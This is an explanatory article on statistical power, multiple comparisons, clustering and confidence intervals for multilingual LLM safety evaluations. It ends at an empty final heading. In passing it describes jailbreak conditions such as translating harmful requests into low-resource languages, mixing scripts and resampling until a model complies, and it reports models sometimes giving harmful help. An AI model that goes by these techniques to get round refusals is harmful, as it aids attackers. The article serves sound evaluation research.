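# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in safety evaluations with many conditions

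## Many conditions, few prompts and rare failures

In a safety evaluation of a language model, researchers send the model requests it should refuse, such as for help with a poisoning, and count how often it helps anyway. Many evaluations repeat the same requests in other versions, such as in Hindi or Swahili, in Morse code, inside a role-play, or with a line claiming that a manager has approved. The results are reported in a table with one row and one percentage per version, and readers look for the versions where the model did worst.

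Each percentage comes from a limited number of prompts, though, so some of the differences between rows are due only to which prompts and answers happened to be in the test. There are standard statistical tools for telling these differences from real ones. The task is harder than usual here because the evaluations combine many versions with few prompts in each, and because recent models often fail so rarely that there are few failures to count.

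### The usual design

In an invented evaluation, a team writes 100 harmful prompts in English and prepares 20 further versions of the whole set: twelve translations, five encodings and three framings. Each version is a *condition*, and the team compares the others with plain English, the *baseline*. The team sends all 2,100 prompts to the model, and a *judge* labels each answer. The judge may be a person, a keyword filter or a second language model. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and found that slightly more than half used language models as judges.

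Suppose the judge finds harmful help in 2 of the 100 English answers and a refusal in 90. The *failure rate* is then 2% and the *refusal rate* 90%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the failure rate, because in the other 8 answers the model misunderstood the prompt or wrote something useless. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a project of government AI safety institutes and partner offices, reproduces one such answer in Telugu, which drifts from a question about someone's parents into an incoherent film-star biography. When models can act through software tools, one response can also be both a failure and a refusal. In *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), a harmful call came with a refusal or an ethical objection in the text in 8.57% of the cases where a model had made a substantive tool call.

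In Swahili, say, the judge finds 5 harmful answers out of 100. The *gap* between Swahili and the baseline is 3 percentage points.

Evaluations test 20 conditions instead of two mostly because an attacker can choose the weakest one. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the attacker's options: translate the request into a language with little safety training, mix two languages in one prompt, or write one language in another's script. According to the brief, most existing benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages out of more than 7,000.

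An average can also hide a condition where the model scores poorly. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) re-examined published harmlessness scores for Vicuna, an older open model. Vicuna's average over ten languages was 69.3, which looks tolerable, but its score in Bengali was 18.4. This is a good reason to report every language separately. The Frontier Model Forum asks for results by language, dialect or script, harm category and method of attack. That advice is sound, but each added breakdown leaves less data behind each result.

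### What a gap of three points is worth

If the team had written a different hundred prompts, or sampled a second answer to each, the counts of 2 and 5 would probably have been different. This variation is called *sampling noise*. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, says that evaluation scores in general are noisy estimates of an underlying quantity, though the literature has largely treated them as exact measurements.

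The *standard error* is the typical size of the noise. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 points for a rate of 20%, 1.4 points for the English rate of 2% and 2.2 points for the Swahili rate of 5%. If the two samples are independent, the 3-point gap between the English and Swahili rates has a standard error of 2.6 points, nearly as large as the gap itself.

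A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For 20 failures in 100, the interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%. An exact method gives 0.2% to 7.0% for the 2 English failures and 1.6% to 11.3% for the 5 Swahili failures. Most of the English interval lies inside the Swahili one.

Another way to put the question starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no difference to find. Here it states that the model's true failure rate is the same in Swahili as in English. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the observed one if that assumption holds. In this example a reader can work it out with coins. The two conditions produced seven harmful answers between them, and if the language made no difference, each was about equally likely to turn up on either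 side. Seven coin tosses split 5 to 2, or more unevenly, 45% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.45. (That is not a 45% chance that the two languages are equally safe. It is a statement about how often equal languages would produce such a split.)

By convention, many researchers declare a gap real when the p-value falls below 0.05. Doing so when the null hypothesis is true is a *false alarm*. For instance, they might report that a model fails more often in Swahili than in English when its true failure rate is 2% in both languages. In each comparison where the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

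The opposite mistake is to miss a gap that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap is there. If the true rates are 2% in English and 5% in Swahili, the coin-toss test at the 5% level, with 100 prompts in each language, detects the difference only about 9% of the time. The Swahili rate would have to be around 13% for the test to reach 80% power, the customary target. A finding of "no significant difference" in an evaluation of this size is therefore very little evidence against a doubling of the risk.

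Well-known test sets also have low power when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) assumed a harm rate of 1% and calculated how often a test would detect that a new model had halved that rate. The power is 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 prompts and 22.6% with AdvBench's 520. Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. Kaur compares models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing two languages.

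### How many prompts a condition gets

Published evaluations vary considerably in size. The benchmark in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) covers four West African languages and is among the smallest. Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench* pairs English with Somali. MultiJail, which Yue Deng and colleagues published in 2023, is an early and often-cited set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a recent set in four. The safety institutes' joint exercise used three separate datasets. The last column below gives the calculated number of failures to expect in one condition if the true failure rate there is 2%.

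| Evaluation | Conditions | Prompts per condition | Expected failures at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSR (Faruna) | English and 4 other languages | 14 | 0.3 |
| Joint exercise (Vij and colleagues), privacy questions from a Japanese dataset | Up to 10 languages | 48 | 1.0 |
| SomaliBench (Unkad Labs) | English and Somali | 100 | 2.0 |
| Lumen-bench (Bonás and colleagues) | 5 languages, each with 6 levels of social pressure and 2 system prompts | 108 | 2.2 |
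| Joint exercise, prompt injections | Up to 9 languages | 251 | 5.0 |
| MultiJail | 10 languages | 315 | 6.3 |
| Joint exercise, general harms | Up to 10 languages | 400, in 4 categories of 100 | 8.0 |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | 4 languages | 670 | 13.4 |

A dataset's total size is a poor guide to how many prompts each condition has. Among the datasets in the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the most common size was between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, but a multilingual dataset divides its total among its languages. In the joint exercise, which is typical, participants translated more than 6,000 prompts but had only 100 per language for violent crime. In Cantonese they had 148 prompts altogether.

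Breaking the results down by attack technique makes the samples even smaller. The 251 prompt injections, which are prompts that try to override a model's earlier instructions, cover 16 techniques, or about 16 prompts per technique in each language if they are spread evenly. If the true failure rate for one technique is 2%, a test of 16 prompts will show no failures 72% of the time. When none of the 16 prompts fails, the true rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The estimate is also imprecise when failures are common, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points at a 50% failure rate.

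The work involved explains much of this. Every added condition needs its own translation or encoding, someone who can check it, and a judge who can read the answers. In the joint exercise, native speakers validated the translations, and people fluent in each language then reviewed the model's answers one by one. Doubling the number of prompts doubles much of that work in every language. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of language models and observed that researchers mostly study non-English languages in large groups, favoring breadth over depth.

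How rare failures are depends on the model and the attack. In MultiJail, ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Bengali was above 28%, according to figures quoted by Bonás and colleagues, which is easy to detect. Its English rate was 0.63%, or 2 failures on 315 prompts (reconstructed). The baseline often has the fewest failures, and every gap in the table depends on it. Newer systems can score near the maximum throughout. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a safety score of 1.00 out of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, in English and over all four languages.

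### How the three problems compound

Many conditions, few prompts and rare failures are each manageable alone, but they cause problems when an evaluation has all three. With one comparison, a small sample only makes the interval wide. With thousands of prompts, a failure rate of 2% is easy to measure. With large samples and common failures, twenty comparisons need only a modest correction.

If a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no true differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The figure will differ somewhat in a real evaluation, because conditions that share a baseline are not independent, and an exact test on counts as low as two produces false alarms less often than its nominal 5% rate.

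Many readers, however, apply no test and just compare the failure rates in the table. If the true failure rate in the invented evaluation is exactly 2% in all 20 conditions, the expected count is two failures per condition. Each condition has about a 5% chance of showing five or more failures, a rate of at least 5%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 65%. Two or three others will probably show 0%. The table would then look like a ranking of languages by safety, even though the differences are due to chance.

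Small failure counts make real differences hard to detect. If a model fails on 2 of 100 English prompts, it must fail on at least 10 of 100 in another condition before the coin-toss p-value drops below 0.05. If a team also wants to keep the chance of any false alarm across the 20 comparisons to 5%, the simplest way is to require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, from each. The other condition then needs at least 15 failures, a gap of 13 percentage points. With 100 prompts, this stricter test will almost never detect a language that truly doubles or triples the risk, from 2% to 4% or 6%.

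Because failures are rare, planning matters more in these evaluations than in a test of arithmetic or general knowledge, where a model may get a third of a thousand questions wrong. A better formula can describe the uncertainty correctly after the data are collected, but it can't make up for having observed too few failures.

### How often the uncertainty goes unreported

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that presented language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and cover all kinds of abilities, so the share for safety evaluations today may be different.

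Developers' own documents can report even less. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. Without both numbers, an outsider cannot calculate a confidence interval for a failure rate or test whether two rates differ.

Studies can do better with little extra work. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, reports the smallest difference its design could detect with 80% power: 10 to 13 points, from about 252 answers per model and condition. It also corrects for its 18 planned comparisons, 16 of which remain significant. The 252 answers include three runs of each configuration, which are not fully independent, so the paper repeats the analysis with one run of each, or about 84 answers, and 13 of the 16 comparisons remain significant.

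## Deciding what is claimed and what counts as one observation

A table of 21 failure rates can support several statements, and each needs its own calculation. If the judge in the invented evaluation had found 10 harmful answers in Swahili instead of 5, along with 7 in Hindi and the same 2 in English, there would be two claims to check. With 100 prompts per language, these counts give some support to the claim that the model is less safe in Swahili than in English, but almost none to the claim that Swahili is its weakest language.

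### Six claims and what each one needs

| Claim | Example | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A rate is below a limit | The model fails on fewer than 5% of English prompts | An upper confidence limit for that one rate |
| A named condition differs from the baseline | The model fails more often in Swahili than in English | One comparison, made prompt by prompt if both conditions use the same prompts |
| Some condition differs | The failure rate is not the same in all languages | A joint test of all conditions, or separate tests at a stricter level |
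| One condition is the worst | Swahili has the highest failure rate | Comparisons of Swahili with every other condition, with an allowance for having picked the highest rate |
| A kind of condition is worse in general | The model fails more often in languages other than English | An analysis that treats the languages, as well as the prompts, as a sample |
| No condition is worse by more than a margin | No language is more than 3 points worse than English | An upper confidence limit for every gap, each below the margin |

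If the team chose Swahili before seeing any results, the coin-toss test applies directly. Twelve coin tosses split 10 to 2, or more unevenly, about 4% of the time, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. If the team singled out Swahili because it had the highest of 20 rates, it is claiming that some condition differs. The threshold is then 0.0025, and the p-value of 0.04 is well above it. To call Swahili the worst language, the team must also show that its failure rate is higher than Hindi's, but 17 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 7 about 63% of the time. English had only 2 failures in 100, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is 6.2%, so the team can't claim a failure rate below 5%.

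The team also can't claim that Hindi is within 3 points of English. The observed gap is 5 points, and the lack of a significant difference between 7 failures in Hindi and 2 in English (p = 0.18) doesn't show that the true gap is within 3.

Statisticians disagree about whether a claim about one named language needs a stricter threshold when the same study tests 19 other conditions. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need the stricter threshold only for a joint claim, such as "some language differs", and not for separate claims about individual languages, however many they make. This is right for separate claims, since testing Hindi doesn't change how often the Swahili test raises a false alarm. But few people read a safety table as 20 separate claims. The headline usually goes to whichever language came out worst, and picking that language from all 20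 results makes the claim a joint one.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

A claim also has to specify which prompts it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. A developer who has fixed a known list of 100 attacks may care only about that list. Usually, though, the 100 prompts represent all the similar requests an attacker could write, so the uncertainty also has to reflect which prompts happened to be written for the test.

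*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) builds a statistical framework on this second view. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large unseen population. The score on each question then has two parts. The first is the question's long-run average, which is the mean score the model would get if it answered that question endlessly. The second is the random deviation from that average in the score for the answer the model actually gave.

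### Ten answers to one prompt are not ten prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful help on the next. An evaluator can reduce this noise by collecting several answers to each prompt. For n prompts with K answers each, the variance of the mean failure rate (the square of its standard error) is

(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n.

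The between-prompt variance measures how much long-run failure rates differ across prompts. The within-prompt variance measures how much single answers scatter around their prompt's rate. A prompt with a long-run failure rate of x contributes x(1 − x) to the within-prompt variance, which is zero if the model always or never fails on that prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part of the variance of the estimated overall failure rate, while adding prompts reduces both parts.

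Miller gives an example in which the questions' long-run scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Failure rates are rarely spread so evenly across harmful prompts. The table below gives calculated standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 prompts with an overall failure rate of 2%. The middle columns show three ways that 2% could arise. The last column shows the standard error if the team instead sent the same total number of different prompts, once each.

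| Answers per prompt | 1 prompt in 10 fails 20% of the time | 1 in 25 fails half the time | 1 in 50 always fails | Same number of answers, all to different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0 |

When 1 prompt in 25 fails half the time, collecting five answers to each of 100 prompts instead of one lowers the standard error from 1.40 to 1.08 points, and collecting ten lowers it only to 1.03. If the team treated its 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate prompts, it would report a standard error of 0.44 points, less than half the correct figure. Following Miller, it should use the prompt as the unit of analysis, averaging the answers to each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

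New prompts are always at least as good as repeated answers in this table, but they take more work. Someone has to write each one, prepare its 20 other versions and check the translations, whereas another answer takes only computing time and a reading by the judge. A few answers per prompt are therefore often worthwhile. A small pilot with several answers to each prompt will give rough values for the two variances and show when more answers per prompt stop helping.

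If the claim covers only the 100 prompts in the test, the between-prompt variance drops out of the formula, and collecting more answers per prompt keeps shrinking the standard error toward zero. The ordinary standard error is then too large, as NIST points out for benchmark accuracy.

Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. In one of his examples, a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero makes the model's answer to each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the minimum variance from 1/12 to 1/4. In a safety test, it can also hide failures. A model that gives harmful help on 20% of attempts at a prompt at the normal setting may refuse every time at temperature zero.

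### How much refusals vary

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this variation in four small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge labeled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels.

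For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a smaller number of answers would give the same label as the majority of the 20. A single answer agreed 92.5% of the time, three answers 95.1% and ten answers 97.8%. These figures pool all four temperatures, whereas most evaluations use only one. A single answer agreed with the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0.

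The 92.5% figure describes the labels of individual prompts, so it does not mean that a single-answer evaluation gets the failure rate wrong by 7.5 points. After one answer, some prompts look safer than they are and others look worse, but these errors largely cancel in an average. Using one answer per prompt therefore makes the measured failure rate noisier but not biased. The instability matters much more to someone who wants to know which prompts the model fails on.

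A majority label can also hide risk. If a model complies 8 times out of 20 and refuses 12 times, the majority label is "refusal", but an attacker who keeps asking will soon get help. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 combinations of prompt and model, and for these the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two. A prompt that fails 20% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts.

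The average failure rate, the majority label and "at least one failure in ten attempts" are different measurements, so an evaluator has to pick one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies formerly known as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the way evaluators combine repeated answers changes what they measure.

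Variation depends heavily on the subject. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if its most common label covered fewer than 16 of its 20 answers. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. A pilot that includes only one type of harm could give a poor estimate of the within-prompt variance for the full test.

### Translations of one prompt form a cluster

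The 2,100 prompts in the invented evaluation are 100 requests, each in 21 versions. If a model explains lock picking in English, it will probably do so in Hindi and Swahili too. The answers to one request therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so the 2,100 answers contain less information than 2,100 unrelated ones would.

Statisticians call such a group of related observations a *cluster*. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

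SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all such pairs, of (s₁ − s̄)(s₂ − s̄).

Here n is the total number of questions, s₁ and s₂ are the two scores in a pair, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. When both scores in a pair are above the mean, or both are below it, the product of their deviations is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, these products average to zero and the ordinary formula holds. If the scores within a cluster always match, each cluster counts as a single observation.

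Miller applied this to Anthropic models' results on MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points, and the clustered one was 1.62 points, 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between two versions of the same question (both figures are reconstructed). If harmful requests behaved similarly, the 2,100 answers in the invented evaluation would carry about as much information as 320 independent ones. The correlation for refusals could be higher or lower, and a team can estimate it from its own data.

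This adjustment applies to an average over several languages, such as "the model fails on 3% of prompts overall". It doesn't widen the interval for Swahili alone, where each request appears only once. In a comparison between Swahili and English, the correlation narrows the interval, because subtracting one result from the other cancels out the difficulty that a request has in both languages.

Besides translating prompts, teams often create clusters by filling one template with different substances or targets, or by asking a language model to paraphrase a few original requests. If the model being tested responds to all paraphrases of a request alike, fifty paraphrases of five requests are closer to five observations than to fifty. The evaluator should treat each original request or template as one cluster.

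### Clark's argument about words, prompts and languages

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem. In a simple experiment, a researcher might time participants as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and find that they read the nouns significantly faster. If the analysis allows only for differences between people, this result means that other people would probably also read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. It doesn't show that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because different words might have given a different result. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized his field for drawing the general conclusion anyway, and called the error the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

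The name comes from the distinction between random and fixed factors. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* defines a factor as *random* if its levels are a sample from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalize. A factor is *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the levels in the study. In the reading experiment, the researcher treated the words as fixed but then wrote about nouns and verbs in general.

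Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which no true effect existed. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among only the people or only the words produced false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time for a test at the 5% level.

Later critics thought researchers had applied Clark's argument too mechanically. Schuurman (2011), summarizing this debate in seminar slides, notes that experimenters often match their words carefully across conditions instead of drawing them at random, and that matching greatly reduces the bias. Most multilingual safety evaluations match in this way because they use the same requests in every language. If the requests are unusually easy, they will be easy in both English and Swahili. The gap between languages can still vary from one request to another,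 so the analysis must treat the requests as a sample if the claim extends beyond them.

Suppose a team tests a model in three languages, with so many prompts that sampling noise vanishes, and finds that it does 1, 2 and 9 points worse than in English. The average gap in those three languages is exactly 4 points. But if the team wants to claim that the model is worse in languages other than English generally, it has a sample of three. The usual 95% interval for the average gap across all such languages runs from about −7 to 15 points, and the team could narrow it only by testing more languages, not by using more prompts per language.

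Evaluators do not choose languages at random. They choose those with many speakers, available translators or a participating government, and related languages such as Hindi and Bengali may well behave alike. A claim about "low-resource languages" based on four of them is therefore suggestive at best, even with a correct formula. Naming the languages tested is safer. A general claim about encodings hardly makes sense, because nobody has defined the population that Morse code and Base64 would be sampled from.

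The same reasoning applies to choices that evaluators seldom think of as samples, such as prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that standard confidence intervals ignore the variation due to these choices and become less reliable as the data grow. Suppose the true failure rate averages 20% across instruction wordings, and the choice of wording typically shifts it by 3 points. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is 4 points, and a standard 95% interval captures the average rate about 88% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error falls to 0.4 points. The interval is now narrow but centered on the rate for one particular wording, so it captures the average only about 20% of the time.

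### What the analysis plan fixes in advance

A team that makes any of these choices after seeing the data can pick the option that gives a more striking result. In the invented evaluation, the team could compare 20 conditions with English on either failures or refusals, and count partial answers as safe or unsafe, which gives 80 possible comparisons. Counting partial answers differently can make a large difference on its own. In Larsen's study, 17.8% of prompts had changing labels when partial help counted as compliance, and 11.4% did when it counted as refusal.

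A written plan removes most of this freedom if the team completes it before seeing any results. For a test with many conditions it should state:

- the main claim, in words specific enough to be wrong, and which other comparisons are exploratory
- the baseline, the conditions, the exact model version and the temperature
- the source and number of the prompts, and the rule for dropping a faulty translation
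- the number of answers per prompt and how the team will combine them
- what counts as a failure, who or what the judge is, and what happens to partial or unreadable answers
- the unit of analysis, the test, the significance level and the family of comparisons that share it
- the smallest gap that would matter, and the power to detect it
- when data collection stops

The International Network calls this *preregistration* and regards it as best practice. It says evaluators should document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

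A team will usually need trial runs to get its prompts and judge instructions working. The Network recommends using separate items for these runs and for the final results, and suggests a rule of thumb of 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 100 prompts per language, that would leave only 20 to 30 to report on. The Network also notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A safety team would do better to write a small extra set of prompts for tuning and keep all 100 for the test.

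The plan still allows exploring the data. If the team notices an unexpected cluster of failures in Telugu, it should report the cluster, label it as exploratory and test for it again on new prompts.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the most formal of the official texts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter for the most advanced models, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary lists ways a company might demonstrate internal validity, including "large enough sample sizes; measuring statistical significance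 and statistical power".

Those are examples, and the chapter sets no minimum number of prompts and no level of power. Under Measure 1.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the "lighter-touch" evaluations that companies run throughout a model's life need not meet these standards.

In the announcement of its statistical report, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis, but again gives no sample size. The International Network gives more direct advice on planning. In guidance that builds on a draft NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it tells evaluators to use power analysis where possible to set the number of items, run several trials per item, and report standard errors or intervals. However, the guidance mainly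 covers tests of model capabilities and expressly excludes refusal testing. An evaluator comparing refusals across 20 languages can use its methods, but must decide without official guidance how large a gap the test should be able to detect.

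## Putting an interval around one condition's rate

Once a team has chosen its unit of analysis, each row of the table is a count, such as 2 harmful answers to 100 English prompts. The next step is to put a confidence interval around the rate. The formula that most textbooks give first works badly when failures are rare, and better formulas take little extra effort.

### Where the textbook interval fails

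The textbook interval, or Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. For 2 failures in 100, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. If the true rate were 5%, which is outside the interval, a test of 100 prompts would show two or fewer failures 12% of the time.

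With no failures in 100 prompts, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A team that tried a single prompt and received a refusal would get the same interval.

Both problems arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. When a sample happens to contain too few failures, the interval is centered too low and is too narrow.

The *percentile bootstrap*, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It draws thousands of new samples of 100 from the 100 observed answers, with repeats allowed, and reports the range of the middle 95% of their failure rates. If the original sample has no failures, none of the new samples can have any.

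### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The *Wilson interval* uses the standard error that each candidate true rate would produce. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. A true rate of 7.0% has a standard error of 2.55 points, and the observed 2% is 5 points away, which is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The upper end is therefore 7.0%. For x failures in n prompts, with z = 1.96, the two ends are

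(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

With 2 failures in 100, the interval is (3.92 ± 3.35)/103.84, or 0.55% to 7.0%. With no failures in 100, the lower end is zero and the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or 3.7%.

The intervals given earlier for the English and Swahili rates are *Clopper-Pearson intervals*, which are exact because they use binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell curve. The upper end is the true rate at which two failures or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. At 7.04%, the chances of zero, one and two failures are 0.07%, 0.51% and 1.92%, which add up to 2.5%. The lower end, 0.24%, is the true rate at which two failures or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

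A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a distribution that states how plausible each rate was before the test. The prior for a failure rate is usually a Beta distribution, because updating it takes only addition. A prior of Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + failures, b + non-failures). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 2 failures in 100 it becomes Beta(3, 99), and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

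The table gives 95% intervals for 100 prompts. *Coverage* is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, which is 2% here.

| Method | 0 failures | 2 failures | 5 failures | Coverage at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.7% to 9.3% | 87% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5% | 1% to 10% | 87% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.55% to 7.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 95% |
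| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.24% to 7.0% | 1.6% to 11.3% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 95% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 2.5% | 0.4% to 6.3% | 1.9% to 10.6% | 98% |

When a model's true failure rate is 2%, the textbook and bootstrap intervals miss it mainly because the model passes all 100 prompts 13% of the time, which gives an interval of zero width.

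### The rule of three

When there are no failures, the upper limit is simple enough to work out by hand. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, the *rule of three*. For 100 prompts, the rule gives a limit of 3%, and the exact value is 2.95%. For the 14 prompts per language in LSR, the small West African benchmark, the rule gives 21% and the exact formula gives 19%. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, and since ln(0.025) is about −3.7, its upper end is roughly 3.7/n.

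To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 prompts with no failures. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000.

*HealMed* (2026) tested language models on medical questions in nine languages and counted explicit refusals to answer. Gemini-3-Flash gave no refusals in 400 answers per language, so by the rule of three, its true refusal rate in any one language could still be as high as 0.75%. Pooling all 3,600 of its answers would lower that limit to 0.08%, but only if the answers were independent. If the languages share the same questions, 400 is the safer denominator. GPT-4o refused 2.00% of the Zulu questions, or 8 of 400 (reconstructed), which gives a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 3.9%.

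### What simulations show about coverage

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rate and can therefore check how often an interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

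The 92.5% is an average over all rates from 0% to 100%, and most of those are easy cases. For a safety test with a true rate of 2%, the relevant figure is the 87% in the table above. The simulation also favors the uniform prior, because the true rates were uniformly distributed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with true rates bunched around particular values. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

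Arawjo (2026) focused more on extreme rates in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. Arawjo simulated pass-or-fail data at 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, six of them at most 5% or at least 90%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size.

| Method | Average coverage | With 15 items | Worst combination | Average width, in points |
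|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

These figures assume independent items, one answer per item and a judge that makes no mistakes (evalstats has a separate correction for judge errors). The bootstrap did better, averaging 91.0% coverage, when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, probably because fewer of those pass rates were extreme. Pass rates in safety tests are more like the extreme ones in the simulations. With a true failure rate of 2% and 15 prompts, 74% of samples contain no failures and give a bootstrap interval of exactly 0%, so the interval can cover the true rate at most 26% of the time.

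### Which interval to use

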